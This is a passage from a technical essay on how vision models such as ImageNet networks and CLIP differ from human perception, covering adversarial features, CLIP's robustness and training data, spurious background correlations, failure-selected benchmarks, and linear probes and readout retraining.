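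For example, babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that objects fall. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies looked at them longer than at supported objects, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. But removing a limit does not always reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees cannot make the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some signs but never acquired the grammar, which is better evidence of a real difference from people than his inability to speak.

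Firestone proposes giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, and adapting the task to each. Several conditions need to match:

- **Viewing time.** The 200-millisecond limit in the 17 tests makes the comparison with single-pass networks fairer, but people might do better with more time, as they did with rotated objects.
- **Response options.** An ImageNet classifier must choose among 1,000 labels, many of them breeds of dog, while people in these experiments choose among 16 everyday categories. Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the detailed labels within each category to get comparable answers.
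- **Prior experience.** Adults have seen drawings and silhouettes all their lives, while a network trained only on ImageNet has seen mostly photographs. A difference on sketches may therefore reflect what each has seen before, as well as how each processes images.

Wolff and colleagues tested the effect of another limit, the amount of fine detail that reaches the brain. The eye and the early stages of vision remove much of this detail, especially when an image appears only briefly. The researchers blurred the test images before giving them to a version of CLIP, without changing the model's parameters. The model's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. Much of the apparent difference between this model and people therefore came from the detail available to each.

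Shrinking CLIP's input images to 64 by 64 pixels raised its κ to 0.35. The previous record, 0.31, belonged to Imagen, an image generator that researchers had adapted to classify pictures. Imagen also shrinks each picture to that size first, so the CLIP result weakens the researchers' suggestion that learning to generate images had made Imagen more human-like.

Some of the improvement may come from the change in accuracy. Blurring lowered CLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average, and a closer match in accuracy allows a higher κ. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest κ any observer could reach with the people in this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and that the maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. They also chose the amount of blur by its effect on these tests. However, a filter based on separate measurements of human sensitivity to detail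 did almost as well, with a κ of 0.365, so tuning the blur to the benchmark does not explain the result.

The choice of images can also create a difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a 2016 study that cropped or reduced photographs until most people could no longer identify the object. If 90% of people recognise one patch and only 20% recognise a slightly smaller one, the "recognition gap" is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but 0.14 for computer vision algorithms, and the researchers concluded that people use features that the algorithms lack. But they had chosen the patches at the point where people began to fail. When other researchers used a network to choose the patches, the network had a fairly large gap and people had a small one.

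People's failures are easy to overlook. In the silhouette test, individual people's accuracy ranged from 59% to 84%, so a model that missed a quarter of the silhouettes would be within the human range. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability, which is roughly the opposite of the error that Morgan's Canon is meant to prevent.

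Researchers can use the distinction between performance and competence to excuse any failure unless they specify which limit on performance caused it. To show that a model has a concept despite failing a test, they would need to remove that limit without changing the model's parameters and find that the model now succeeds. The change must also not give away the answer. Offering two names instead of 1,000 makes the task easier for a model that recognises the object, but a model that doesn't recognise it would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

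### Useful features that people cannot see

Human vision has been the standard in the arguments so far. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenge this by arguing that networks use features that people cannot see but that do predict the label. Their evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to make a network give the wrong label. They call a feature non-robust if it predicts the label on ordinary images but such changes can make it indicate the wrong one.

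In the main experiment, researchers changed a photograph of, say, a dog very slightly until a trained network labelled it "cat". They then put the photograph into a new training set with the label "cat", although people would still see a dog. They did this for the whole dataset, choosing each new label at random, so that only the tiny changes, and not the visible animal, predicted the label. A new network trained on these seemingly mislabelled pictures could still classify unaltered photographs far better than chance. It must have learned something from the tiny changes that also distinguishes real cats from real dogs.

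In a second version, the new label depended on the original class, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". The visible animal now predicted the training label, but a network that relied on the animal would call ordinary dogs cats. Networks trained on this set also did better than chance on ordinary photographs, so they had relied at least partly on the less visible features.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a network uses features that tiny changes to an image can alter because they help it produce correct labels, which is all its training rewards. In their view, the network is not making a mistake about the data. Its use of these features conflicts with people's wish for a classifier that tiny changes cannot fool.

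*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use real features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the real features are small parts of features meaningful to people, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network might react to a faint trace of whiskers that people would ignore.

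*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection. If non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, other training methods should also learn good representations from them, but the paper reports that methods that train without labels mostly cannot. So the features may be useful mainly for the kind of labelling task in which researchers found them.

Buckner proposed in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that these features could be errors, real properties of objects, or artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the world and the system that processes it. Lens flare in a photograph is an artefact. Someone who knows how cameras work can use it to infer where the sun was, even though the flare isn't an object in the scene. An artefact can therefore carry real information, but relying on it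 is risky without knowing how it arises. One could look for artefacts by changing the camera, the image processing or the network's design. A feature that disappears when only the camera changes probably does not belong to the animal.

Whether a network that relies on non-robust features has the concept "cat" depends on which changes the task is meant to cover. If the task covers only ordinary photographs, the network might label every cat correctly while using very different features from those people use. It fails if the task also covers tiny deliberate changes, because its label changes while the cat remains clearly visible. By the same standard, a medical classifier could use a pattern that no doctor can see, as long as the pattern indicates the disease itself and still does so at new hospitals and on new scanners.

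### Training on human similarity judgements

Researchers can also compare which objects models and people treat as similar. In an odd-one-out task, people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. For a model, researchers compare its representations of the three images, find the most similar pair and take the remaining image as the model's choice. This tests how the model organises objects rather than whether it names them correctly.

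Athreya and Malladi gave 45 models 500 such triplets. CLIP agreed with people's most common choice 49.8% of the time, the best result among the 15 models tested through their representations. A ResNet-50 scored 42.6%. Always choosing the same position would score 39%. People's choices were 86.3% consistent when researchers repeated the task. Ten of the 23 commercial models, which answered in words, did better than CLIP.

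Models can also learn from these judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, first trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices. They then fine-tuned other vision models to give their representations a similar structure. People group objects at several levels. For instance, they treat two dogs as similar, but they also treat a dog and a fish as similar when the third object is a chair. The fine-tuned models matched human judgements better across these levels and were more robust to distribution shifts.

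This suggests that human judgements contain information that helps a model generalise, perhaps because they reflect differences between kinds of object that remain when appearance changes. Whether the models' remaining errors became human-like has to be measured separately. In Athreya and Malladi's tests, models that agreed with people on one task often did not on another, with rank correlations between tasks ranging from 0.15 to 0.62. A model could therefore learn to group objects as people do and still misclassify different silhouettes from the ones people get wrong.

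## Whether models trained on web images generalise or have seen more

Most of the failures described so far come from networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, did far better on many tests of distribution shift. It may have learned features that remain useful under distribution shift. But its training set may also have included so many sketches, blurred pictures and odd angles that the test images were no longer unusual for it.

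### Training on captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training takes a batch of images with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each image's list resembles the list of its own caption more than the lists of the others. If s(x, c) is the similarity between image x and caption c, the model's probability for caption cᵢ is

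p(cᵢ | x) = exp(s(x, cᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(x, cₖ)/τ)

where τ controls how strongly the model favours the closest caption. With similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to three captions and a τ of 0.1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The loss falls as the right caption's probability rises.

The same formula can also classify images. Engineers write one caption per class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption closest to the image. The captions' lists of numbers serve as the readout weights, so no readout has to be trained on labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

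*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compares its best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that is equally accurate on ImageNet.

| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
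| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

Effective robustness compares models of equal in-distribution accuracy, so the gaps in this table are roughly CLIP's effective robustness. The last row exaggerates CLIP's advantage because ImageNet-A contains photographs that a network similar to the ResNet-101 had misclassified. ObjectNet's images were not selected using any model's errors, but the gap is still 40 points.

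Part of the jump comes from how each model reached 76.2%. A network trained on ImageNet can learn quirks in how that dataset was collected, which help on ImageNet's own test images and nowhere else. Zero-shot CLIP doesn't have this advantage. When Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's labelled images to fit a readout to CLIP's representation, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) also found that effective robustness dropped significantly after this step, although the image network had not changed. High effective robustness therefore depends on both the representation and the readout. Zero-shot classification doesn't guarantee it either, since *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found some zero-shot CLIP models that were not robust.

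Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the variety of its images, captions during training, captions at test time, and the loss function. To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, they recovered the original web text for several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained models on those pairs. The effective robustness of these models was no higher than that of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing.

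In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning CLIP with captions made it no more robust to changed background colours than fine-tuning it with plain labels. They used nine classes of object, each of which had its own background colour 80% of the time, and captions didn't help even when they named that colour. They also proved, for a simplified linear model with one intended feature and one background feature, that a model trained with captions will rely on the background if it is prominent enough and almost always accompanies the object.

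### Taking the familiar images away

If variety is the cause, CLIP may simply have trained on pictures like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They used LAION, an open collection of captioned web images. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that resembled the test image more closely. A CLIP model trained on the rest therefore had no closer matches to the test images in its training data than a network trained on ImageNet.

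Without near-copies of the test images in its training data, CLIP was less accurate on some tests, but its accuracy stayed high overall. It fell from about 50% to about 45% on ImageNet-Sketch and from about 73% to about 69% on ImageNet-R. CLIP's 45% on sketches is still far above the ResNet-101's 25.2%, so near-copies explain only a small part of its advantage.

But this procedure leaves many sketches in the training set. It removes a sketch of a violin that closely resembles a test sketch but keeps a sketch of a teapot that doesn't, and a model could still learn from the teapot how drawings represent things. In a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore sorted LAION by style. They built one training set of only natural photographs and another of only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. A model trained on the photographs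 has seen practically no renditions of any object.

This time a significant part of the accuracy on the unseen style disappeared. The researchers concluded that web-scale training gives only the illusion of generalising to new styles. That wording is strong, since some of the accuracy survived, but the two studies are consistent. CLIP doesn't need to have seen a nearly identical sketch, but it gains a lot from having seen sketches. The earlier digit networks likewise needed negatives of other digits before they could reliably recognise a negative of a 9.

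### Distortions that are rare on the web

The same doubt applies to ImageNet-C, the benchmark of noise, blur and similar corruptions. The makers of *LAION-C* searched LAION for the names of these corruptions and easily found pictures that resembled them. They then designed six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of similar colour.
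- Glitched shifts horizontal strips and colour channels sideways.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as bent line segments in the original colours.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other images.
- Luminance checkerboard changes the brightness of alternate squares in a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities, and at the highest, either people or a standard vision transformer does no better than chance. Applying every distortion at every intensity to 273 images from each of 16 broad categories produces more than 130,000 altered images.

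Low accuracy on such images could just mean that the distortions had destroyed the information that identifies the object. To rule this out, the researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP-trained transformer on more than 336,000 other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best person and best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | similar |
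| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | similar |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | similar, people ahead at the highest intensity |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | model far ahead |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | model far ahead |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | model far ahead |

The altered images therefore still contain enough information to find the label. The middle column does not measure generalisation, because the distortions were in-distribution for the fine-tuned model. The researchers also suspect that this model used features that people would not, so the objects in these images may not be recognisable to a person.

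They compared 58 models with 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. In each trial, a person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories. The last column of the table shows the results. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any network on distorted images.

The comparison takes the best of 58 models and the best of 19 people, which gives the models more chances of a lucky high score. But luck could also raise the best person's score considerably, because 11,400 trials over 30 combinations of distortion and intensity come to only about 20 pictures per person in each combination, if everyone saw equal numbers. Neither effect is likely to explain the models' large lead on stickers, shapes and checkerboards.

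It is harder to establish that the distortions were new to the models. Models do worse on them than on ImageNet-C, which is some evidence, but familiar images can also be hard to classify. There is also evidence from a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, which was about 70 between LAION and the new images and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This measure uses the representation of a CLIP-trained network, so it shows that the new images are more unusual in such a network's representation. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist on the web, but they must be much rarer than blurred photographs, and it would be difficult to explain the best models' results by exposure alone.

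The models made different mistakes from people. Their error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on other images, though differences in accuracy could account for some of the low values. The researchers did not test which cues the models used, but they think the best models combine many, probably including leftover background pixels, so that no single distortion disables them.

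### Animals in uncommon places

Web images also contain spurious correlations. For example, most photographs of polar bears show snow, both on the web and in ImageNet. Wang and colleagues built a test called CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP depends on such correlations. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then compared one CLIP model's accuracy on each kind of animal across backgrounds, and kept 45 classes in which accuracy varied by more than 5 points. In each class, the "easy" group contains photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy, and the "hard" group contains those with the background that gave the lowest. For polar bears, the model scored 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

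| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion, filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
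| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

ViT stands for vision transformer, and L models are larger than B models. Every CLIP model lost accuracy on the hard group. Larger models and models trained on carefully filtered data lost less. As in the camera-trap study, adding images alone helped little. Training the ViT-B/16 on 2 billion LAION images instead of 400 million reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points.

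Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. As with ImageNet-A, their choice of photographs makes this comparison unfair, because a background that misled ImageNet networks but not the CLIP model used for selection could not enter the test. The first two rows of the table give an idea of the size of the effect. Both models have the same design, but the drop is 6.7 points larger for the one used to choose the groups. Some of this difference may come from the training data, but the other CLIP models' drops are too large for selection with that one model to be the whole explanation.

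The hard photographs may also be hard for reasons other than the background. For example, the animals in them might be further away or partly hidden. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, checked this by cutting the animals out and placing them on plain grey. If the background caused the whole drop, the two groups should have become equally easy. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of it remained, so the background explains less of the CounterAnimal result than the original paper suggests. A second version, which kept the background and only indicated where the animal was, reduced the gap from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but it is a weaker test because the misleading background stays visible.

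CLIP does rely on backgrounds, however. In the same study, removing the background raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports about 42% accuracy on spiders against a beach background when the model had to choose between "spider" and "crab". Guessing would give 50%, so the beach was biasing the model towards "crab".

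CLIP does much better than older networks on some of these tests. On images of objects pasted onto random backgrounds, CLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 91.9% in Rubinstein and colleagues' tests, whereas Xiao and colleagues' best ResNet-50 scored 75.6% in 2020. But training on text has also introduced new kinds of failure. *From What to How* (2025) found over 220 cases in which CLIP confused an ImageNet class with something else. In some, the class name had two meanings, as "crane" does, and in others, misleading text in the picture caused the error. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual cues, but much less reliable when the class name was ambiguous or the picture contained misleading text.

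Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, can show the same tendency. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked such a model about objects that were absent from the picture although their usual surroundings were present. The model wrongly reported the object in 56% to 65% of cases. In one set of pictures, the researchers had masked the object out, which can leave a hole in its shape. But the rate was still 56% in another set, where the pictures had never contained the object, so such holes cannot explain that result. Training aimed at this error reduced the rate to between 12% and 23%. The models in the study were small open ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so these rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

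### Images chosen because models fail on them

Two papers from 2026 report large drops in performance for vision-language models and other current systems. Both use test images selected by how badly some model does on them.

For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) took everyday and street photographs from existing collections and used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each picture matched the name of an object in it. They counted the object as out-of-distribution if the score was very low or if the name of something else scored higher. Objects that both models placed in this category went into the hard set. They then asked the models being tested whether the picture contains the object and, separately, whether it does not, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o answered 92.0% of the ordinary items correctly and 65.1% of the hard ones, while Gemini answered 91.1% and 63.5%.

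"Out-of-distribution" is used unusually here, for hard items that come from the same photographs as the ordinary ones. In the hard items, the object is marginal to the scene or has an unusual form. A fork half hidden behind a plate would qualify, though such images are common on the web. The drop therefore at least partly reflects greater difficulty, and it does not show how well the models perform on images from a new source.

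Which scoring models are used seems to matter little. When Lin and colleagues replaced both with two others on one of the collections, the accuracy of four vision-language models changed by at most 2.2 points. But any scorer of this type will tend to pick out objects that are hard to see. The number of scorers matters more. Most models did worst when two scorers had to agree, and somewhat better with three. Lin and colleagues chose two because they judged that this best matched what is out-of-distribution for the models. They based that judgement on the models' low accuracy, so the choice favours a large drop in accuracy.

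The wording of the prompt also changed the scores. Asking Gemini to work step by step raised its accuracy on the hard items from 63.5% to 73.5%, so it could recognise some of the objects it had missed. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, even on ordinary items.

Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, generate new images instead. The name refers to changes that are neither tiny nor extreme. Their procedure works in rounds:

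1. A language model takes a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and proposes ten changes to it. Each adds another object, alters the dragonfly's appearance or changes the setting.
2. A second language model discards captions that it finds too improbable as text.
3. An image generator makes one picture from each remaining caption, and an object detector discards pictures in which it finds no dragonfly.
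4. A ResNet-50 classifies the rest. The picture with the highest loss goes into the test, and its caption is the starting point for the next round.

After up to three rounds, accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification. It fell by about 23% on questions about images, where a small vision-language model made the selections.

The artificial look of the pictures does not by itself explain the drop. On images generated from the plain captions, the models' accuracy was no more than 1% lower than on real photographs, and sometimes higher. But this check covers only plain captions. A generator asked for a dragonfly on a teacup with tiny planets around it could more easily leave out or distort the dragonfly.

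The detector should reject such pictures, but when people checked 699 generated images, they saw no sign of the named object in 79 that it had accepted. The paper calls the detector's 84% success rate recall in one place and precision in another. On either reading, between 13% and 16% of the accepted images lacked the object. Choosing the hardest picture raises this share, because a picture with no dragonfly in it is very hard to classify as a dragonfly. If eight pictures pass the detector in one round and each has a 15% chance of lacking the object, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73%. If the ResNet-50 always gave such a picture the highest loss, most of the selected images would lack the object. The real share is probably lower, since a difficult picture that does contain the object can also have a high loss, but nobody has measured it for the selected images.

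Another problem is that many of the pictures show more than one object. Adding a hot-air balloon was the change that six different selecting models most often agreed was hardest, and "balloon" is itself an ImageNet class. A classifier that answers "balloon" for a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon is marked wrong for naming something that is there. Sivakumar and colleagues found that adding objects caused almost the whole drop, while changing the setting or the object's appearance had smaller effects. The same objection applied to ObjectNet's cluttered rooms. It is weaker for the questions about images, because a model asked "Which animal is this?" is told what to look for. That may be one reason the drop there was only half as large.

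There is also some evidence that the selected changes are hard for models that took no part in the selection. Three zero-shot models scored 11.9 points lower on pictures with the hot-air balloon than on other variants of the same picture. For the four next most common changes, they scored 2 to 9 points lower. Models therefore share weaknesses, but these differences are much smaller than 45%, and competing or missing objects may again explain part of them.

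### One right answer and sixteen right answers

The strongest models now correctly answer most visual questions that people find easy. *HumanVQA* (2026) collected human answers to questions about images. On 518 of the questions, at least 85% of people were right. Eleven strong models all answered 261 of these correctly, and there were only two that nine or more of the models got wrong. If the models shared one serious shortcut, we would expect more questions that nearly all of them got wrong.

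A single correct answer can still hide unreliable performance. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting mugs without steam or naming the colours of letters in a neon sign. The tasks come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model attempted every task six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

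C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For five right answers out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. A family's score is the product of this figure over its four variants, so one mistake in 24 attempts reduces it from 100% to 33%.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16, they averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. People answered 90.8% of the original tasks correctly on one try. If their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get all four variants right only 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. The stricter score therefore shows that the models are not fully dependable, but it doesn't show that people would do better.

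Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so this test too contains selected images. The selection is less of a problem here because people had to find the tasks easy, reviewers removed ambiguous ones, and 16 of the 18 models came out after the collection was complete. Their high scores on a single try show that models overcame their predecessors' failures within months.

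Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, most often a misjudged position or direction, or a miscount. Many visual errors are to be expected, since 58% of the tasks include pictures. One of the tested models classified the errors, but a second model gave almost the same share. More reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score on the stricter measure from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

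The errors do not suggest that the models lack the ability to count or judge position. Among the top 12 models, failing one task only weakly predicted failure on its variants, and most families with an error had it in only one of their four variants. Yet different models often failed on the same variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same picture and question, while the other three variants caused few errors. Something specific to that variant must have caused these failures, and a test containing only one of the other three would not have revealed it.

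## Whether the intended feature is present inside the model but unused

A classifier that labels a waterbird in a forest "landbird" may still compute a feature for the bird's body. Suppose the representation contains one number for the bird, b, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and one for the background, g, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. If the readout computes b + 2g, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is labeled "landbird". A readout that used only b would label it correctly without any change to the representation.

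A failed test is compatible with three explanations:

- The representation lacks the intended feature.
- The representation contains the feature, but the readout gives it too little weight.
- The feature works on familiar images and breaks down under the shift.

To tell whether the intended feature is missing from the model or present but unused, researchers can freeze the representation and fit a new readout on familiar kinds of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

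| Explanation | New readout on familiar images | Same readout on shifted images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature missing | fails | fails |
| Feature underweighted | succeeds | succeeds |
| Feature breaks down | succeeds | fails |

Waterbirds can separate only the first two. Its test set contains the same kinds of bird and background as the training set, in different proportions, so a bird feature that works on the training set is unlikely to fail on the test set.

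### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen feature from the activations of a frozen layer. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images, each with one shape, one texture and one colour. They trained networks to classify the images by one of these features, then trained probes for all three.

Training made the target feature easier to decode than it was in an untrained network, and made the other two features harder to decode. Probes for those two features still did better than chance. A network trained to report colour does not need shape, so decoding shape from its representation does not show that its answers depend on shape.

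A successful probe does not show that the network learned the feature. In one test, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random filters preserve much of the information in a picture, and the probe can learn to extract it. A probe's score on a trained network therefore needs to be compared with its score on an untrained one.

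Training can weaken a model's representation of a predictive feature. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on images whose colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. Colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained network, but shape was harder to decode from some layers than before training. They also trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. An easy feature, which a weighted sum could compute, matched the label 80% of the time, and a hard one, which required combining inputs nonlinearly, matched it 90% of the time. The network relied on the easy feature even though it was less predictive.

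Probes could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more flexible probes did little better. But the probes could still recover individual inputs about 80% of the time, so the network had kept much of the raw information without combining it into the feature. This is close to the first explanation.

### Refitting the readout

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied the same idea to the label itself. Their method has five steps:

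1. Train the network in the ordinary way, with the spurious correlation left in the data.
2. Freeze every layer except the readout, and discard the readout.
3. Take a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group, such as waterbirds on land.
4. Compute the representation of each image and fit a new readout to it by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
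5. Compare worst-group accuracy before and after.

The researchers repeated the fourth step on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The averages in this table count each group in proportion to its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
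| CelebA hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

Only the readout changed, so the frozen representation already held enough information to recognise most waterbirds on land and most blond men. A missing feature therefore cannot explain most of these failures. Average accuracy fell because the shortcut helps on the training mix.

A related experiment suggests that the original readout made some use of the bird. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation scored 73.8% on its worst group. When the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7% with its original readout. A network trained without any conflicting images went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks used the bird, but a conflicting background could override it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's scores for a Waterbirds image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird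 alone and the background alone, much as in the b + 2g example.

Refitting the readout did less to reduce reliance on texture. A new readout trained on stylised pictures raised an ImageNet network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on these pictures gave 81.4%. Refitting produced about a fifth of that increase, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Shape bias is a flawed score, but the gap suggests that this network's preference for texture lies mostly in its representation.

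### Where the features came from

The Waterbirds and CelebA networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. The bird features may have come from that pretraining, in which case the results provide little evidence about what a network would learn from Waterbirds alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, using stacked pictures like those Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed a harder picture that always matched the label. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A refitted readout could still identify the bottom half accurately if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit disagreed with the label in 1% or 5% of training images, a refitted readout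 could identify even the car or truck almost as accurately as a network trained only on the bottom halves. A network that relies mostly on a simple shortcut can therefore still learn the harder feature, unless the shortcut is perfect and the other feature is much harder to learn.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a case where refitting failed. The method trains on edited copies of images in which each suspected shortcut varies at random. In one experiment, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet classified Waterbirds-style images with a watermark as a second shortcut. In the other, a smaller network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating.

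| Training | Birds, pretrained network | Cats and dogs, from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| New readout only | 95.7% | 19.0% |
| Whole network retrained | 98.2% | 71.3% |

These are worst-group accuracies. A classifier using only the cats and dogs can reach about 73%, so retraining the whole network recovered nearly all of the achievable accuracy. Alavi concludes that the original network never represented the animals. This may be too strong, because the new readout's 19.0% is well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which means it was still following the shortcuts. Refitting with group labels, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, reached 43.6% on the same task. A better readout might therefore exist, but a weak or missing animal feature is still the most likely explanation.

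Besides differing in pretraining, the second experiment has more shortcuts and harder images than the first. However, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues varied pretraining in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) and found that it greatly affected how well a refitted readout performed. The first explanation also has theoretical support. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a two-layer convolutional network quickly learns the spurious feature while its response to the intended one barely changes from its random starting value.

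### Features that break down

The third explanation is more plausible for failures on noise and blur, because the networks that fail on noisy or blurred pictures recognise the clean versions. Kirichenko and colleagues' results on stylised images allow a rough check. They trained either the readout or the whole network on a mixture of ordinary and stylised pictures, then measured accuracy on two shifted tests.

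| Part trained on the mixture | ImageNet-R (artworks, cartoons and toys) | ImageNet-C (corruptions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Readout | 27.2% | 40.7% |
| Whole network | 27.6% | 45.7% |

On corrupted images, changing the readout gave 0.9 points of improvement, while changing the whole network gave 5.9, which suggests that corruptions damage the representation itself. On ImageNet-R, the readout accounted for nearly all of the improvement, but accuracy stayed so low that something else must cause most of the errors. A stricter test would fit a new readout to labelled images with the same shift. If the new readout succeeded, the information would have survived the shift in a form that the old readout could not use.

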